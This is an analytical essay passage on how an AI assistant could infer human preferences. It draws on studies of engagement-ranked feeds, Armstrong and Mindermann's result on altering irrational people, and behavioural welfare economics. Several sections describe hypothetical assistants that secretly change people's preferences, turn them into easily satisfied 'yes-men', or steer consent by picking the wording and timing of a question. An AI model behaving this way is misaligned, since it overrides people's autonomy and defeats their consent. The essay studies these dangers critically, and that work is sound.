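Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But among political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those choices were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. This suggests that the time people spend on political tweets is a poor guide to whether they want to see them.

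The researchers also tried ranking tweets by what people had said. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a feed from each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

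So asking people what they want can have a drawback, at least for anyone who thinks they should hear from their opponents. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets by preferring those that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the researchers chose to reduce hostility, and no participant had asked for it. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

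The newer evidence is about people's values rather than their views of single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. Participants stated how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model identified which values the posts in their feeds expressed. The researchers compared the ranking of values in participants' answers with the ranking in their feeds, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order).

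People's values correlated moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed, at an average of 0.302. But their values correlated negatively, at −0.150, with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain this mismatch. People tended to like or repost posts that expressed values they shared. The tendency was much weaker for replies, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. According to documents that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether replies cause the mismatch. They had only 961 usable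 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and 6.8 per cent of such actions were replies, so the finding about replies probably rests on about 65 of them.

If they are right, the algorithm's error doesn't require anyone to be irrational. A woman who sees a post she thinks is dangerous may reply because, now that the post is in front of her, arguing with it is the best thing she can do. She may still not want to see more posts like it. An assistant that sends her more such posts because she replied has mistaken her preference about how to respond to a post for a preference about which posts to see.

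### An assistant that takes people to be irrational

Suppose now that the assistant accepts the account Ben's friends would give, that he wants to sleep but fails on the nights when his phone is beside him. Left alone, he gets an average reward of 0.5 a night. If he were perfectly rational, he would get 1. An assistant that could change Ben himself, so that he always did what is best by his own reward function, would therefore gain him 0.5 a night, which is his regret.

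Armstrong and Mindermann show that this holds in general. Unless a person is already fully rational, the best policy π\* earns her more than her own policy π:

V(π\*, R) > V(π, R)

An assistant that maximises her reward will therefore replace her policy if it can. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that served an irrational person well would not always obey her. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "the darker side" of that argument, because such a robot would take control away from her altogether.

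If the phone were Ben's only problem, the assistant would not need to change him, because moving the phone every night also gets him 1. But he eats too fast, puts off going to the dentist and quarrels with his brother. Changing Ben once would take less work than endlessly arranging every situation so that he does well in it.

Most people would hate to be altered in this way. An assistant with a correct reward function would take that dislike into account, which might solve the problem. But if Ben's regret is 0.5 a night, the assistant will leave him alone only if his dislike of living as an altered man is greater than 0.5 a night. People who manage their lives worse have more to gain from help, so they would need a stronger dislike to protect them from being altered.

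The assistant would also need a definition of altering someone. Secret brain surgery clearly counts, and keeping the phone in the kitchen probably doesn't. Hypnosis is harder to classify if Ben asked for it after a month of hints from the assistant. An assistant that searches for the highest reward will find any way of altering people that the definition fails to cover.

Even a fully rational person isn't safe from an assistant that is slightly unsure what she wants. Suppose that Grace is fully rational but life is hard, so the most she can get is 0.6 a day. The assistant could make her into someone who keeps to her old routine and also says "all is well" at breakfast, which by her present reward function would cost her 0.001. It gives a probability of 1 per cent to the idea that what she really wants, once it has changed her, is to live exactly like this, which would be worth 1 a day. The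 expected value of changing her is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.599 ≈ 0.603

which is slightly more than 0.6. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a reward that someone thinks improbable still decides what he should do, because it is so large. Here the assistant can choose which new wants to give her, so it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that is told to satisfy human preferences but is able to change them. It might turn people into fanatics for whatever goal is easiest to achieve. The post suggests detecting this by comparing two instructions that mean the same thing as long as people's values stay as they are, but slightly favour different goals if the AI can change those values. If the AI would produce different fanatics under the two instructions, the values it claims to have learned came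 from the AI and not from the people. The post explains that the test fails if the AI makes people into yes-men who agree to anything, because almost any version of the instruction would favour that.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that comes from a commitment a person has thought about and can still revise. This distinction seems right, and it explains what is wrong with the yes-men, who could never revise anything. The paper also describes a milder danger, in which an AI faithfully carries out a person's stated aim while gradually making her less able to change it.

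A designer could try to prevent all this by telling the AI to satisfy the preferences people would have had without its influence, but this would also exclude changes people are glad of. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* separates two kinds of change. Some come from learning facts, as when a person stops wanting a medicine because she learns it doesn't work. An assistant can allow for these by asking what she would want if she knew more. Other changes give her new wants that are no better informed than her old ones, as when she takes up the cello so that she can come to love it. An assistant that served only the preferences she would have had without it could never help her with anything it had introduced her to.

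### Asking first

The assistant could ask Ben what he wants instead of guessing. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to his wanting sleep, 0.3 to his wanting to avoid it, and 0.1 to the degenerate accounts. Moving the phone without asking has an expected gain of 0.3. If a truthful answer would tell the assistant which account was right, it could move the phone only when Ben wanted sleep, and the expected gain would be 0.6. It should therefore ask if the question bothers him by less than 0.3. If it instead assigned 0.99 to his wanting sleep and 0.01 to his wanting to avoid it, his answer would add only 0.01 to the expected gain, and the assistant would do better not to disturb him.

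This assumes that the assistant learns something from Ben's answer. Armstrong's superintelligent AI already knows what Ben would say, so it would gain no evidence by asking him.

Asking can also matter as a way to get permission. A man who is certain that his neighbour would lend him her ladder should still ask before taking it, because it is hers. An AI that was certain of Ben's answer could have the same reason to ask before touching his phone. The need for permission would apply whatever Ben really wanted.

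Such a rule works only if the AI can't choose how to get the answer. Ben says yes to a phone-free bedroom at noon and no at eleven at night, when the phone is in his hand. An AI that predicts him perfectly also knows which wording, hour and mood would produce a yes. If it uses that knowledge to get a particular answer, it is steering him, even if he agrees to everything. Its designers could reduce the danger by fixing the wording and the time of day in advance, but choosing between noon and eleven would come close to deciding for Ben what he wants.

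The main difficulty for real systems is that people answer few questions but leave many clicks. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already predict how users would answer surveys and give those predictions some weight, but still give engagement the most. Experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers this way can make users more likely to stay. Companies may therefore have some commercial reason to survey users, but only until using the answers reduces the time people spend on the platform.

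### Acting only where the accounts agree

A cautious assistant might act only when the action would help a person, or at least do no harm, under every account of her preferences that it considers possible. If it allows every account that fits her behaviour, it can never do anything useful. For any reward function that fits her behaviour, the negative of that function also fits, so an action that benefits her under one harms her equally under the other. The rule therefore permits only actions that make no difference to her.

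The assistant therefore has to exclude some accounts first. If it assumes that people do not want the reverse of what they seem to want, the remaining accounts are that Ben wants to sleep, that he wants to do whatever he does, and that he wants nothing. Moving the phone then either gains him 1 or makes no difference, so the rule permits it. But the rule forbids it again if the assistant also allows the fully rational account in which scrolling is worth 1 to him and sleeping in the other situation is worth only 0.2.

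The AI could still put a box with a timed lock beside Ben's bed for his phone. If Ben is fully rational, the extra option does him no harm because he can ignore it. If he wants to sleep and knows his weakness, he may lock the phone away before he is tempted. A button that plays the next video automatically would also do no harm to a fully rational man, but it would hurt one who gives in to temptation. So a new option that helps people bind themselves can be harmless on both accounts, while one that tempts them is harmless only if they are fully rational.

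This caution is worst for the people whose wants are most in dispute. If David's friends think his addiction prevents him from getting what he wants, and some theorists think he is simply choosing cocaine, the two sides will agree on little that would help him. If his friends are right, leaving him alone isn't neutral, because he loses as much from the assistant's inaction as he would from an equally bad decision.

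### Deciding which choices count

Economists who advise governments face a similar problem when people's choices are inconsistent. Behavioural welfare economics is the study of how to judge people's welfare despite these inconsistencies.

In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that uses neither a planner nor a reward function. Roughly, one thing is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when she could have had the first. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, depending on how or when the choice comes up, the criterion doesn't rank them. It also rests on the normative assumption that people's consistent choices are good for them. That assumption rules out the anti-rational account.

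The criterion doesn't settle whether scrolling or sleeping is better for Ben, who scrolls when his phone is in reach and sleeps when it isn't. Bernheim and Rangel let an observer exclude choices that a person made while misunderstanding her situation. In their example, American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they want to be run over. If the observer could also exclude the nights when Ben's phone was in reach, sleep would count as better for him. But Ben knows that the phone is there and what it does to him, so he doesn't misunderstand his situation as the tourists do.

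Brain data might help decide which choices to leave out. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) argues that they can do so only if the measurement is valid, the data can distinguish between competing models of the decision, and the person using them says openly what she counts as welfare and considers which institution will act on the result. In the paper's words, neural data "cannot replace normative argument about what counts as welfare".

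*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines a "welfare selector" as a rule that assigns to each institutional setting the set of preferences that counts there. One selector could let Ben's preferences at noon govern his bedroom, and another could let his preferences at eleven do so. Any judgement about his welfare uses a selector, but the definition does not determine which selector is right, so somebody has to choose.

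The same paper defines a "manipulation externality" as harm that one agent does to another by strategically changing how the other forms her preferences. The definition excludes changes that come from public information or from a person's own "admissible" learning. The campaign that made Farah spend her savings on lottery tickets would probably count, but a published report on the odds of winning would not. Her friend's opera evenings are harder to classify because the paper's definition depends on what kind of learning is admissible.

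In 2016, Robert Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux wrote that they saw no psychological evidence that each of us contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, which a faulty psychology prevents from getting what it wants. They objected to this picture of a person, which much of this field relies on. Economists who use it try to work out what the inner agent would choose.

Their criticism applies to Ben's case too. Suppose someone corrected every error in Ben's reasoning and gave him unlimited attention and memory. He might still want to scroll when he saw the phone and want to sleep when he didn't. Neither want would be a mistake in reasoning, so there would be no hidden preference for the assistant to recover. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function can look much like the inner agent's preferences, with the planner as the faulty psychology around it. The criticism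 is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel, who rank options by people's choices and do not claim to find hidden preferences, but even they need some idea of what it means to choose without a mistake.

Sugden proposes judging an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people, whatever they turn out to want. An assistant that followed this proposal would give Ben the box with the timed lock and leave the phone where it was. This respects him and does not require a decomposition. The proposal seems less suited to an AI that can steer people. If the AI can predict and control which of two options Ben will take, having both gives him much less freedom than it would in a shop. The proposal also gives little reason to object to a platform that offers endless moreish videos, as long as the user is free to leave.

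### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should follow standards that suit its role, instead of trying to satisfy someone's preferences. People already judge one another by such standards. A librarian can do her job well without knowing what a reader wants from life, as long as she finds the book he asked for, keeps his borrowing private and mentions that a newer edition has come out.

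The paper accepts that an AI can maximise a reward function in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much cost matters to them compared with quality. It proposes other standards for an assistant that helps with everything. A good assistant, on this view, "does not presume certainty" about what a person wants. When that person faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and does not pretend to know which is best. It lets her values change but does not manipulate them, and it may refuse to help her harm someone else.

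The proposal is closer to current practice than it sounds. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and describe this as learning human preferences. But raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not whether they would like to receive it themselves. The paper concludes that developers are in effect already teaching models the norms of a role.

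Some of these norms protect Ben without anyone having to decide what he wants. One is "Do not move a person's belongings without permission", because anybody can check whether the assistant has followed it. A rule like this would also stop the assistant from turning him into a perfectly rational man, however much he stood to gain. This is an advantage over the other approaches, which all have to weigh his gain against something else.

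Other norms do depend on a decomposition. The assistant can't avoid manipulating Ben's values unless it has some idea of which changes in them are his own. The paper also suggests that when people wish harm out of anger, the assistant might dissuade them "from acting against their better nature". To do that, it would have to know which of their wants belong to their better nature. The paper says that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, and treats this as a separate task from learning how to help.

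The paper proposes that the people a system affects should negotiate its norms, because they disagree about too much for any single measure of their combined preferences to be acceptable. In its example, people rate content for harmfulness, and most of them do not notice that an image demeans some group. A system that follows the majority will then harm that group, so it may be better to give more weight to the people the content would hurt. Deciding how to weight the ratings is a judgement about fairness, and collecting more ratings from the same majority would not replace it.

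A role can also supply an assumption about what Ben wants when his behaviour doesn't settle it. If he signs up for a sleep coach, the coach may assume that he wants to sleep, just as a driving instructor may assume that a pupil wants to pass the test. But signing up is also behaviour, so it doesn't settle what he wants either, and at eleven at night he may try to cancel. He and the company could agree beforehand whether a cancellation takes effect at once or the next morning, without deciding whether he knows better what he wants at noon or at eleven.
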